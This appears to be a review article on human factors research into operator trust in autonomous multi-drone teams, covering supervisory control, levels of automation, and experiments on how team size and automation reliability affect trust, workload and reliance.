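# Operator trust in autonomous multi-vehicle teams: the effects of team size, reliability and a part in planning

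## How one person supervises several vehicles

In an autonomous multi-vehicle team, one person, the operator, supervises several drones, ground robots or other vehicles while software does most of the driving, routing and scheduling. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, want to know how many vehicles an operator can handle and how far that number depends on the operator's trust in the software. Much of the work concerns unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs, or drones), and much of the early motive was military staffing. In 2007 the American Predator and Shadow drones each needed a crew of two. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) described the effort to reverse that ratio so that one person would run several aircraft.

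### A search with four drones

In an invented example, one operator uses four drones to search for a group of lost walkers. Most of the tasks come from a simulator that Barr, Levy and colleagues built for one operator and six drones in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025). Their participants had five minutes to set up and twenty minutes to search.

During set-up, the operator reads a message about the missing group and studies a map that the software has divided into small areas. For each type of area, they choose an altitude, a speed and two confidence thresholds for the image-recognition software, or accept the defaults. The drones then take off and sweep their areas in parallel lines.

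Three minutes in, drone 2's camera picks up a shape that passes the higher threshold. The drone stops and an alert appears. The operator opens the camera view, sees a tree limb and rejects the sighting. Meanwhile, drone 4 has found something that passes only the lower threshold, which triggers an alert with a time limit. Drone 4 scans around the object, and if confidence in the detection stays low, the software drops it, whether or not the operator has looked.

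At minute 7 drone 3 gets stuck and sends no alert. The operator has to notice on the map that it has stopped moving and then fly it clear by hand, leaving the other three drones unwatched for that minute. At minute 10 the operator learns from a new message that the walkers had meant to follow the river, so the operator raises the probability for the areas along the bank and sends drone 1 there. At minute 13 a low-battery warning arrives for drone 4. At minute 16 drone 1 sends another high-confidence alert, and this time the shape is a person.

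*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, a 2020 paper on emergency drones, lists the operator's tasks after a drone sights a possible victim in a river search. The operator confirms the sighting from the imagery, confirms that the drone should keep tracking the victim, and notifies the incident commander, who sends a boat. The operator then checks that the tracking drone has enough battery and recalls the others.

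### Supervisory control and its three loops

The operator did no flying except for the minute with drone 3. Researchers call this kind of work supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for automated machines, watches them and steps in from time to time. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), lists five roles for the supervisor, taken from the engineer Thomas Sheridan: planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the outcome. In the search, the operator planned and instructed by choosing the thresholds, monitored by watching the map, and intervened by freeing drone 3. Raising a threshold because of the tree limb would be learning.

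A control loop is a repeated cycle of measuring, comparing the result with a goal, and correcting. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe three nested control loops for a drone. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next loop, navigation, takes the drone from waypoint to waypoint, on time and clear of no-fly zones. The outermost loop manages the mission and the payload, which here is the camera. It covers deciding where to search, what an image shows and what to do about it. They add a further loop for the health of the aircraft, such as its battery and motors, which the operator checks only now and then and may neglect when busy.

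Each outer loop depends on the ones inside it. A drone has to fly stably to follow its route, and it has to be on its route to film the river bank. An operator who flies by hand must therefore put flying first and give the route and the camera whatever attention remains. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite numerous Predator crashes as examples of what happens when operators get these priorities wrong.

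One person cannot fly four drones by hand. The innermost loop needs continuous correction, which a person can give to only one aircraft at a time. A drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 100 metres during ten seconds without steering. Navigation is less urgent, but it also takes more work as the team grows, because every drone has its own route and each route has to stay clear of the others. Once software runs both inner loops, each vehicle needs the operator only occasionally, so one person can supervise several. The number of vehicles one person can supervise is the system's "fan-out", which depends on how long a vehicle can go without attention and how much attention it then needs.

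In 2007 Cummings, Bruni and colleagues argued that automation could not, in general, supply the judgement that the mission loop requires. Software has since taken over part of that loop too. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes search drones that use a language model to interpret clues such as a dropped backpack. Depending on the result, a drone carries on, changes its own search, calls on the other drones or refers the decision to a person. With *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), the operator types one sentence about what needs checking, and the software plans the flights and reports the incidents it detects, with pictures. Its developers have not yet tested it with human participants. In *GURU* (2026), which covers large teams of aircraft, people still set the mission's intent and constraints,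 handle exceptions and have the authority to approve.

### Levels of automation

The usual scale for how people and software divide a decision has ten levels and goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Suppose drone 2's camera shows an orange shape outside the drone's search area, and the decision is whether the drone should leave its path for a closer look.

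| Level | Division of the decision | Drone 2 and the orange shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator does everything | The operator spots the shape and sends the drone |
| 2 | Software offers all the options | The screen lists every possible response |
| 3 | Software narrows the options | The screen lists the best two or three |
| 4 | Software suggests one option | The screen suggests a closer look; the operator enters the command |
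| 5 | Software acts if the operator approves | The drone stays on its path until the operator presses "approve" |
| 6 | Software acts unless the operator vetoes in time | The drone leaves its path after 15 seconds unless the operator presses "cancel" |
| 7 | Software acts, then informs the operator | The drone goes, and a message follows |
| 8 | Software acts and informs only on request | The drone goes; the operator learns why only by asking |
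| 9 | Software acts and chooses whether to inform | The drone goes; a message may or may not follow |
| 10 | Software acts alone and ignores the operator | The drone goes, and the operator has no say |

Level 5 is management-by-consent and level 6 is management-by-exception. They differ most when the operator does nothing. Under consent, the drone keeps to its path and the orange shape may go unexamined, while under exception the drone goes whether the operator agreed or was looking at another screen. Consent therefore takes attention in proportion to the size of the team. If each drone makes one proposal every two minutes, the operator must answer two a minute with four drones and four a minute with eight. Under exception, operators don't have to answer, but to stop a bad decision they still have to catch it before the time runs out.

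The American Patriot air-defence missile system has both modes, and its record in Iraq shows that a veto can be of little use. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, report that operators had about 15 seconds to reject a launch in the automatic mode. That was too little time to sort out the false targets the radar was known to produce, or to check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. In March and April 2003 Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Poor training and confusing displays also contributed. Researchers call it automation bias when people accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and a short veto period gives operators little time to check.

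Researchers apply these labels less consistently than the table suggests. Chen and colleagues at one point use "consent" for levels 3 to 5. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment with one operator and four simulated drones, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) use "veto" for a level 7 condition, in which the software marks a target first and the operator can change the mark afterwards. A system can also have different levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so a drone may detect objects with no human help and still need consent before it leaves its path.

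### Trust and reliance

At every level above the first, the operator has to judge how much of the software's work to accept. Much of the field has adopted the definition of trust in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). Trust is a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The search meets both conditions. The operator cannot watch four cameras at once, so they cannot be sure what the software has missed, and a missed walker may die.

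Reliance is the operator's behavior in accepting, checking or overriding the software's output. Lee and See distinguish it from trust by placing both in a sequence. Beliefs about the automation shape an attitude, which is trust; that attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act. For example, an operator who believes that drone 4's detector has made few mistakes may trust it, intend to let it drop its own weak detections, and therefore leave the camera view closed. Other researchers define trust as the willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which places it at the intention stage. Two studies of "trust" can therefore measure different things.

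A trust rating and an act of reliance can part company at several points along the way. Chen and colleagues give a simple rule for when an operator ought to step in:

*p*(operator correct) > *p*(automation correct)

If the operator would judge 80 per cent of the images correctly and the software 90 per cent, the operator should leave the images to the software. In practice, the operator knows neither number and relies instead on self-confidence and trust in the software. A person who trusts the software a good deal will still override it if they trust themselves more. Some people know that the software is better and override it anyway, because they want to keep control of the decision. Others trust it but have no time to switch it on. An operator with three alerts waiting may also accept a fourth recommendation without trusting it, because they have no time to check it.

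The automation's reliability is the share of its actions or recommendations that are correct. An experimenter can set this figure in advance in a simulator, but in the field somebody has to estimate it from past missions. A single percentage also does not distinguish false alarms, like the tree limb, from missed people.

Calibration is the match between trust and what the automation can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short of them. They also describe specificity, the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of the system, which is important when there are several vehicles. After drone 2 reports a tree limb as a person, an operator with highly specific trust becomes warier of that detector on that kind of ground, while one with less specific trust becomes warier of all four drones, including their navigation,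 which did not cause the error.

### How researchers measure these things

Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by counting what people do. In *Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue*, Ahlskog, Bahodi and colleagues (2024) had ten Swedish search-and-rescue professionals supervise simulated drones and then rate statements about the system's ability, integrity and benevolence from 1 to 7. Rebensky and colleagues also used trust questionnaires, but they counted the pictures that participants took by hand as well, treating these as a sign of distrust because the drones were already taking pictures for them. This count does not depend on self-reports, but participants might also take pictures because they are bored or confident in their own eye.

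Researchers cannot directly measure calibration, meaning how well an operator's trust matches the software's reliability, because a 5 on a seven-point trust scale does not correspond to a particular percentage of reliability. They can check whether trust ratings rise and fall with reliability, or whether operators step in mostly when the software is wrong.

Workload is the mental demand on the operator. The standard questionnaire, the NASA-TLX, has people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Barr and colleagues gave it after every second search, so each set of answers covered two searches and could not show a brief rise in workload, such as when a drone got stuck. Bodily signs and time spent busy can track workload as it changes, though Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan warn that bodily readings are noisy and vary greatly from person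 to person.

Situation awareness is the operator's knowledge of what the vehicles are doing and what will happen next. It has three levels: perceiving the facts, understanding them and predicting what will follow. To test it, Ahlskog and colleagues froze the screen without warning three times in each mission and asked one question for each level, such as which drone had caused an alert, what its battery level was and what would happen next. The answers can be marked right or wrong, which is a major advantage over asking operators how aware they feel. Critics object that the freezes may disrupt the task and that operators who expect questions may watch the screen differently.

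### From trust to the number of vehicles

The argument linking trust to team size draws heavily on a 2002 experiment by Ruff and colleagues on simulated aircraft. Suppose each drone makes 20 recommendations an hour and 95 per cent are correct. On average, an operator with one drone encounters one error an hour and an operator with four drones encounters four, although the software is equally reliable. If people respond to the errors they see, trust could fall as the team grows.

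Lower trust then adds to workload, because a wary operator opens camera views to check what the software has already judged. Checking one drone leaves less time for the others, so workload limits how many vehicles the person can handle. Lower trust adds this work only if the operator also relies less on the software. An operator who gives the software a low rating but keeps accepting its output has no extra work to do.

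Taking part in planning may raise an operator's trust. For example, an operator who helped plan a drone's route knows why it turns away from a river, and so has less reason to check on it. But planning also takes attention, so even if it raises trust, it could use up the time saved by checking less.

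## The 2002 experiment that linked trust to the number of vehicles

The claim that imperfect automation reduces trust more in larger teams comes from one simulator experiment with 12 participants. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper published it in 2002, in a paper whose title begins *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*. A decision aid is software that recommends what to do, and they used "fidelity" to mean its reliability. They wanted to know how many aircraft one person could control while searching for targets, and how much that number depended on the reliability of the advice and on how much the software did without the operator's approval.

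### The task and the design

Each mission had four targets at unknown locations, three enemy and one friendly. The participant had to find them and destroy the enemy ones while avoiding enemy fire. The aircraft followed preprogrammed paths, so the participant mostly dealt with events as they came up. This description comes from *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, McCarley and Wickens's survey of drone research, which summarizes each study.

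Ruff and colleagues varied three things. Participants controlled one, two or four aircraft. They worked manually, under management-by-consent (an automated aid acted only if they approved) or under management-by-exception (it acted unless they vetoed). The aid was either always correct or, when the experimenters planted errors in it, correct 95 per cent of the time.

Two groups of about six people each used a different version of the aid, one more reliable than the other. The other two factors varied within each group, so every participant worked with all three team sizes. The experimenters sensibly did not tell participants which version they had, since people who have heard "95 per cent" may simply rate the number. Participants therefore had to form an opinion from what they saw the aid do.

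The main performance score was mission efficiency, the number of enemy targets destroyed divided by the number of missiles fired. A participant who destroyed all three enemy targets with five missiles would score 0.6. Ruff and colleagues also recorded the damage the aircraft took and how many of the aid's errors participants caught. Participants rated their workload, situation awareness and trust. They rated workload with the NASA-TLX and with SWORD, in which people compare conditions in pairs and judge which was more demanding.

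### Performance, workload and situation awareness

Mission efficiency and aircraft survival were both highest under management-by-consent. Efficiency was about the same under manual control and management-by-exception. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that manual control did not reduce operators' workload, while management-by-exception did too little to keep them involved.

The error counts fit that explanation. Participants with the 95 per cent aid caught more of its false alarms under consent than under exception. Under consent, a false alarm is held until the operator answers, whereas under exception it goes through if the operator is busy with another aircraft.

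Consent also produced the highest ratings of situation awareness, followed by manual control and then exception. The ratings fell in all three modes as the number of aircraft grew, most steeply under manual control. They were especially low when participants had the 95 per cent aid under exception, the condition in which an operator most needs to notice a mistake.

The workload results were less favourable to consent. Under both manual control and consent, NASA-TLX scores rose with the number of aircraft. On SWORD, participants rated manual control as more demanding than either automated mode, and consent as more demanding than exception when the aid was imperfect. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra work under consent to double-checking, which would also explain why participants caught more of the aid's errors in that mode.

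### What happened to trust

Ruff and colleagues report in their abstract that the level of automation "interacted with the other factors" for trust. This means that the effect of automation level on trust changed with the number of aircraft, the reliability of the aid or both. The abstract does not give the direction of the change, so readers have mostly relied on reviews, which differ on it.

The fullest version is in Chen and colleagues. The table shows how, in their account, trust changed as the number of aircraft increased.

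| Reliability of the aid | Manual control | Management-by-consent | Management-by-exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | Trust rose | Trust rose, and was highest here | No direction given |
| 95 per cent | No direction given | Trust fell | Trust fell |

When the operator had to approve each action and the aid was always right, adding aircraft did not reduce trust and seems to have increased it. But trust fell as aircraft were added when the aid was wrong one time in twenty, whether or not the operator's approval was required.

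McCarley and Wickens summarize the result much more briefly, saying that trust in the automation decreased as the number of aircraft increased. Both accounts can be true if theirs describes an average over all the conditions. Suppose that, between one aircraft and four, trust rose by half a point in the group with the perfect aid and fell by a point and a half in the other group. The average would then fall by half a point, although half the participants had become more trusting. A rule based on that average would serve operators with a perfect aid badly.

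The two reviews report the directions of the effects but not their sizes, and the abstract reports neither. Lower trust could mean a fall from 6 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale or a fall from 6 to 3, which would have very different consequences for anyone deciding how many aircraft to give an operator.

The rise under manual control is also hard to interpret. McCarley and Wickens describe manual control as the baseline without automation for managing events, so participants had no recommendations to trust. They may have been rating the preprogrammed flight or the simulator as a whole. If trust rose with the number of aircraft even without recommendations, the aid's perfect record may explain less of the rise under consent than it first appears to.

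The fall with the imperfect aid may simply reflect the extra errors that come with extra aircraft. Suppose the aid makes ten recommendations per aircraft, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that an operator with one aircraft sees no error at all is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

For that operator, the 95 per cent aid looks exactly like the perfect one. With four aircraft and 40 recommendations, the chance of an error-free mission is

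0.95^40 ≈ 0.13

The numbers are invented, and experimenters who plant errors may fix the count in advance instead of leaving it to chance.

### The 2007 summary

Five years later, Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and Mitchell summarized the trust result in one sentence of *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, a review mainly about how many vehicles one person can handle. They wrote that when reliability decreased, trust declined as the number of vehicles grew, but that it "improved when the human was actively involved in planning and executing decisions".

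The first half agrees with Chen and colleagues. The second half needs more care, partly because operators in the 2002 experiment did not plan the flight paths, which were preprogrammed. An operator who took an "active part" was either approving and rejecting the aid's proposals, under consent, or handling events without it, under manual control. Neither resembles working with the software to draw up a search plan, set its priorities or decide which areas to leave for later. In the four-drone search for lost walkers, the rough equivalent of what Ruff and colleagues tested is pressing "approve" before a drone leaves its path. They did not test the set-up phase, in which the operator chooses altitudes and thresholds.

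The sentence also suggests that taking part restores trust lost through unreliable software. Chen and colleagues report that the rise in trust under consent and manual control occurred when the aid was perfect. With the 95 per cent aid, trust fell as aircraft were added, both under exception and under consent, where operators had to approve every action. Operators may still have trusted the aid more under consent than under exception at any given team size, which would justify the word "improved".

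Cummings, Bruni and colleagues then likened the result to 2004 findings by Dixon and colleagues, arguing that systems which cause distrust reduce the number of vehicles an operator can handle. The 2002 ratings alone don't support this claim, because the experimenters set the number of aircraft, and a participant who had lost trust in the aid still had to fly the mission with all four. To show that distrust lowers the limit, an experiment would have to hold the aid's errors constant and show that people who trust the aid less start to fail at a smaller team size. Otherwise the errors could be lowering both trust and performance, with neither affecting the other.

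Citing Ruff's 2002 and 2004 experiments together, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also concluded in the review that consent was superior to exception and appeared to give the best performance and situation awareness and the most trust with up to four aircraft. That fairly describes the 2002 results, at least where the aid was perfect, but the 2004 results do not support it.

### The 2004 follow-up

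Ruff, Calhoun, Draper and colleagues reported two further experiments in *Exploring Automation Issues in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2004). Participants had a broader job than before. They responded to unidentified aircraft, revised routes, identified targets in images and monitored a mission status indicator. The software helped with two of these tasks by proposing new routes and target identifications.

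The first experiment compared two aircraft with four, and management by consent with management by exception. The gap between its reliability levels was much wider than in the 2002 experiment. The software was right about images either 75 or 98 per cent of the time, and about routes either 75 or 100 per cent of the time. Under management by exception, participants had 40 seconds to override a decision about an image and 15 seconds to override a new route.

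The follow-up reproduced part of the earlier pattern. With the less reliable software, participants dealt with fewer images, made more errors and gave lower trust ratings. With four aircraft, they took longer over images, routes and the status indicator, left the aircraft in threat zones for longer and rated their workload higher. The experiment could have repeated the 2002 result, since it varied both the number of aircraft and reliability and measured trust. But neither McCarley and Wickens nor Chen and colleagues, who reviewed it, mention any effect of the number of aircraft on trust, alone or in combination with reliability. The follow-up therefore can't be cited as a replication, although the omission doesn't prove that Ruff and colleagues looked for the effect and failed to find it.

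The advantage of consent also disappeared. McCarley and Wickens found no consistent difference between the two modes in the results, and they pass on a plausible explanation. Forty seconds was long enough that participants under exception often carried out the recommended action themselves before the software did, which made exception very close to consent. They did this more often with two aircraft than with four. Chen and colleagues note that participants made little use of the automation throughout the follow-up.

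In the second experiment, Ruff and colleagues therefore varied the time limit. Participants always had four aircraft, with 15 or 40 seconds for an image and 10 or 15 seconds for a route. The shorter limits raised workload ratings under management by exception and made performance worse on both tasks, although the researchers had expected this mode to reduce workload when time was short. Ratings under management by consent stayed about the same. Participants finished tasks fastest under management by exception with a short limit, which suggests that they were hurrying to check the software's decisions before it acted on them, with less time to do so.

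This second experiment could not test whether trust depends on the number of aircraft, because the number never changed. It also slightly weakens the evidence for a link between reliability and trust. The reliability levels were the same as in the first experiment, but they affected only one measure, the percentage of images handled correctly. If participants rated their trust again, the difference between 75 per cent and near-perfect software had no detectable effect on their ratings. This may be because people who seldom let the software act have less chance to judge it.

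### How strong the evidence is

The 2002 experiment was well designed. Each participant worked with one, two and four aircraft, so differences in how trusting people are do not explain the effect of team size. Participants also did not know how reliable the aid was, so they could not simply give the rating the experimenters seemed to expect.

The experiment's weak point is the comparison between its two groups of six people. Later researchers care about this comparison because trust changed one way with a perfect aid and the other way with an imperfect one. One way to test this finding is to calculate how much each person's trust changed between one aircraft and four, then compare the changes in the two groups. With groups this small, a standard two-sided test at the 5 per cent level has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.8 standard deviations. Psychologists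 already call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large, and the test would detect one of that size only about one time in four.

Small groups also make a positive result less secure. If one person in a group of six rates their trust three points lower than the others do on a seven-point scale, the group's average drops by half a point. Experiments this small tend to overstate the size of any effect they detect, because only unusually large differences reach statistical significance.

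The experiment also tested a narrow range of reliability, comparing an aid that made some errors with one that made none. An aid that is never wrong gives the operator no evidence against it, however many aircraft there are. The experiment cannot show whether trust would fall faster at 80 per cent reliability than at 95, or whether people who already expect mistakes would react to a few more. The 2004 experiments covered a wider range, but they did not vary reliability in small steps either.

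Ruff and colleagues measured trust with ratings alone, but they also counted the errors that participants caught, which is close to a measure of reliance. Trust was highest in the consent mode, at least when the aid was perfect, and with an imperfect aid participants also let fewer false alarms through in that mode. High trust ratings evidently need not go with careless acceptance. Perhaps participants were rating the arrangement as a whole, and felt comfortable with the aid because it could not act without their consent.

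Finally, the experiment tested only three team sizes and stopped at four aircraft. The results can show a direction over that range, but not whether trust keeps falling at eight aircraft or levels off once operators learn what kind of mistakes to expect. Participants with more aircraft also had more events to handle and less time for each, and they probably met more of the aid's errors. Any of these could have lowered trust.

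These results are a reasonable basis for the hypothesis that operators lose trust in slightly unreliable software more readily when they supervise more vehicles. However, data from 12 people and a follow-up with no reported repetition are not enough to establish the effect.

### How later papers cite it

Later researchers have often left out the conditions of the 2002 experiment. Rebensky and colleagues cite it, along with a 2018 study by Nam and colleagues, for the statement that the level of autonomous decision-making can affect trust as the number of drones increases. This is defensible and close to the abstract, but it omits reliability, so readers would not learn that trust moved in opposite directions with the two aids. It also omits how small the groups were. The same paper cites Ruff and colleagues for a more general warning that too much automation lets people "slack off" until it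 is too late to intervene. The low awareness ratings under exception are consistent with this, though overload can make a person lose track of four aircraft as easily as idleness can.

Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues give the broadest version of the rule in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (2023). They write that "any decrease" in the reliability of synthetic teammates contributes to a loss of trust, and that the effect is compounded as the number of drones increases. The original experiment tested only one decrease, from 100 to 95 per cent, with at most four aircraft. Hartzler and colleagues attribute the rule to a 2006 paper by Cummings and colleagues and do not mention Ruff. Their reference list does not include that paper, only a 2007 chapter by Cummings and others on predicting how many drones an operator can handle. A reader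 who followed the citation would not easily discover that the rule matches a result from 12 people in a simulator two decades earlier. In Hartzler and colleagues' own test, 28 participants supervised four drones in some missions and eight in others, and trust did not differ between the two team sizes.

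## How automation errors change an operator's trust

For a given number of vehicles, operators generally trust automation more when it is right more often. They adjust their trust in small steps, comparing each outcome with what they expected. A mistake usually lowers trust more than a correct recommendation raises it, so automation that is right most of the time can still lose an operator's trust.

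### How each recommendation changes trust

The most detailed measurements come from a memory test that did not involve vehicles. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people saw a series of pictures and then 40 pairs, each with one picture from the series and one new one. For each pair, they picked the picture they remembered, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether it was right, and then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

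| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A wrong recommendation lowered trust roughly three times as much as a correct one raised it. Trust fell most when participants gave up a right answer to follow the aid. The same mistake lowered trust less when they ignored the advice. A drone operator might likewise forgive a false detection they spotted by checking the camera more easily than one that sent a rescue boat to an empty river bank.

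If +1.5 and −4.3 are typical steps, gains and losses cancel out at a reliability *r* where

1.5*r* = 4.3(1 − *r*), so *r* ≈ 0.74

Trust should gradually rise when reliability is above about 74 per cent and fall when it is below. Final trust was 57 in the 70 per cent group, 74 in the 80 per cent group and 82 in the 90 per cent group. Yang and colleagues found no sign that the individual changes in trust differed between the groups. People ended up trusting the less reliable aid less because it made more mistakes.

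This sum is only a rough guide, because trust levels off with repeated use, and it does not show whether the aid improves performance. By this sum, trust in the 2002 experiment's aid, which was right 95 per cent of the time, should have risen as extra aircraft brought more recommendations, but it fell. Either errors reduce trust more in a combat simulation than in a picture test, or something other than the errors was lowering trust.

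Participants in the memory test also learned the outcome every time, but drone operators often do not, and an undiscovered mistake cannot lower their trust.

According to earlier research reviewed in *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, people tend to expect near-perfect performance from automation. When expectations are high, they lose more trust after an automation failure than after a human error.

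### Early failures, recovery and improving automation

Trust can recover quickly when people can see that the automation is working again. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a driving experiment with 20 people per group, trust fell after an early failure. It was rising again ten seconds after a second failure ended. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, a study with a simulated farm vehicle, found lower trust when errors were more recent. These results suggest that a false alert in the third minute of a search would lower trust at the end of the search less than one in the eighteenth minute.

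Three experiments in which the automation gradually improved or got worse had very similar designs, but their results for trust differed. They gave people 300 trials with an aid whose reliability either rose from 50 to 100 per cent or fell from 100 to 50.

Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) found that trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analysed data from 80 people who judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange. They detected no change in trust in either group. Participants may not have noticed that the aid was changing, because the images were almost evenly split between the colours and they never learned the right answers.

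Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, therefore gave another 80 people the right answer after every trial. People who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout, even after its reliability had fallen to 50 per cent. Those who started with the poor aid did not trust it more as it improved. The statistics may overstate how certain this difference is, because Holland and Neyedli appear to have counted repeated ratings from the same person as independent.

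These results seem inconsistent with the memory test, where people also got feedback and revised their trust after every pair. One possible reason is that the colour experiments asked for a rating only every ten trials, by which time people may have settled on an overall opinion. If the finding applies to drones, operators who first used an unreliable version of a detector may keep distrusting it after an update fixes the problem.

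### Reliability and trust in drone tasks

Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues had 131 people supervise four drones in a two-hour simulation and check the software's recommendations about camera images (*The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance*, 2016). In one task, participants counted symbols, and in a harder one they checked whether the software had marked the right tanks as targets. The group whose software was right about 87 per cent of the time trusted it more than the group whose software was right 60 per cent of the time.

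The researchers made the mission undemanding to tire participants, who did become less engaged. Reliance on the software fell over the two hours, and fell further when the software was unreliable, although tired people might be expected to rely on it more. Perhaps participants came to see evaluating the software's advice as an extra task and stopped doing it. They had also seen more errors by the end, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of fatigue from that of experience.

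This experiment measured reliance imperfectly, as the share of recommendations that participants confirmed. Someone who ignored the software and judged every image correctly would still have confirmed 87 per cent of the recommendations in one group and 60 per cent in the other. Some gap between the groups would therefore exist even if nobody relied on the software. The software's accuracy cannot explain the fall in reliance over time, because it stayed roughly constant.

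The US Army got a much less clear result from trained operators. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) had 22 Army drone operators control the camera of one simulated Gray Eagle for an hour. Their main job was to find an important target in a busy civilian area. They also tested software that alerted them to enemy armoured vehicles. Its alerts were right 90 per cent of the time for half the operators and 70 per cent for the rest.

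Two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups. (For one of them, the report gives a *t* value of 3.0 with a *p* value of 0.77, which are incompatible. The *t* value was probably meant to be 0.30.) Operators with the better software rated it as more consistent, so they seem to have noticed the difference in quality. They also agreed more strongly that, when uncertain, they believed the system rather than themselves. That one answer is weak evidence of greater trust, since neither full questionnaire showed it.

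Wilson and colleagues concluded that their method had failed to produce different levels of trust. They had planned for 34 operators, but the pandemic interrupted recruitment. With 11 people per group, a standard test has about a 60 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, the size they expected. The observed difference was less than a fifth of that size. Errors may also have mattered little in this task, because operators had to verify every alert anyway and a false one required little more than a look through the camera.

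Fatigue seemed to widen the gap between the two groups. On the researchers' trust measure, it was 0.4 points among the least tired operators, 1.4 in the middle group and 5.0 among the most tired. This fits the two-hour simulation, where unreliability reduced people's reliance on the software more as they tired. But splitting 22 people by reliability and three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four per combination on average, and most had started the session after a working day of more than 12 hours.

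A larger experiment found a clear effect of reliability and also tested whether explanations could raise trust. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 120 missions, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. Software recommended one of the two and was reliable on either 65 or 90 per cent of missions. Everyone saw the scores behind the recommendation, and half the participants also saw how the software had adjusted them for hazards such as thunderstorms.

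Trust averaged 3.14 out of 5 with the more reliable software and 2.30 with the less reliable software. The extra explanation had no detectable effect on trust, but it changed how people behaved. Participants with the 65 per cent software were worse at accepting good advice and at judging whether the information behind it was accurate, but only when they didn't get the explanation. Correct decisions took 13.5 seconds on average with the explanation and 18 without it.

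The explanations helped less against bad advice. Among people who had them, those with the more reliable software rejected 65 per cent of the wrong recommendations, while those with the less reliable software rejected 76 per cent. The group with the more reliable software may have stopped looking closely at the explanations because the software was usually right.

Some of the difference in trust may have come from the instructions. Gegoff and colleagues told one group that the software was "highly reliable" and the other that it was "only reasonably reliable". Participants rated their trust only once, at the end, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of using the software from the effect of being told how reliable it was.

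### Misses and false alarms

An operator needs to respond differently to false alarms than to misses. Suppose two versions of a drone's detector each check 100 areas, ten of which contain a person, and both are right 96 per cent of the time. One version finds all ten people but raises four false alarms. The other raises no false alarms but misses four people.

| | Detector with false alarms | Detector with misses |
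|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 14, of which 10 are correct | 6, all correct |
| Areas with no alert | 86, all empty | 94, of which 4 contain a person |
| Sensible response | Check the alerts; leave quiet areas alone | Act on the alerts; check quiet areas |

Researchers who study alarms call acting on an alert "compliance". They often use "reliance" to mean not acting because there is no alert. Reliance usually has a broader meaning, so "reliance on silence" is clearer here. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) developed this distinction through two experiments with simulated drones, linking false alarms to compliance and misses to reliance on silence.

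It was harder to tell whether false alarms or misses damage trust more. A false alarm interrupts the operator, who looks and finds nothing, while a miss may go unnoticed. If false alarms lowered trust more in an experiment, the reason could be that people noticed more of them.

In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), 68 participants monitored simulated drones using a collision-avoidance aid that was prone to either misses or false alarms. The researchers made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Both lowered trust by a similar amount, but participants complied with alerts more when the aid was prone to misses and relied more on its silence when it was prone to false alarms.

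These were reasonable responses to the two aids, but a single trust score would not have shown them. An operator who rates their trust in a detector at 3 out of 7 may be ignoring its alerts or searching by hand every area where it raised none, and these behaviours affect the mission very differently. In real missions, false alarms and misses are unlikely to be equally noticeable, so false alarms may damage trust more even when misses do more harm to the people the drones are looking for.

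### Repeated failures

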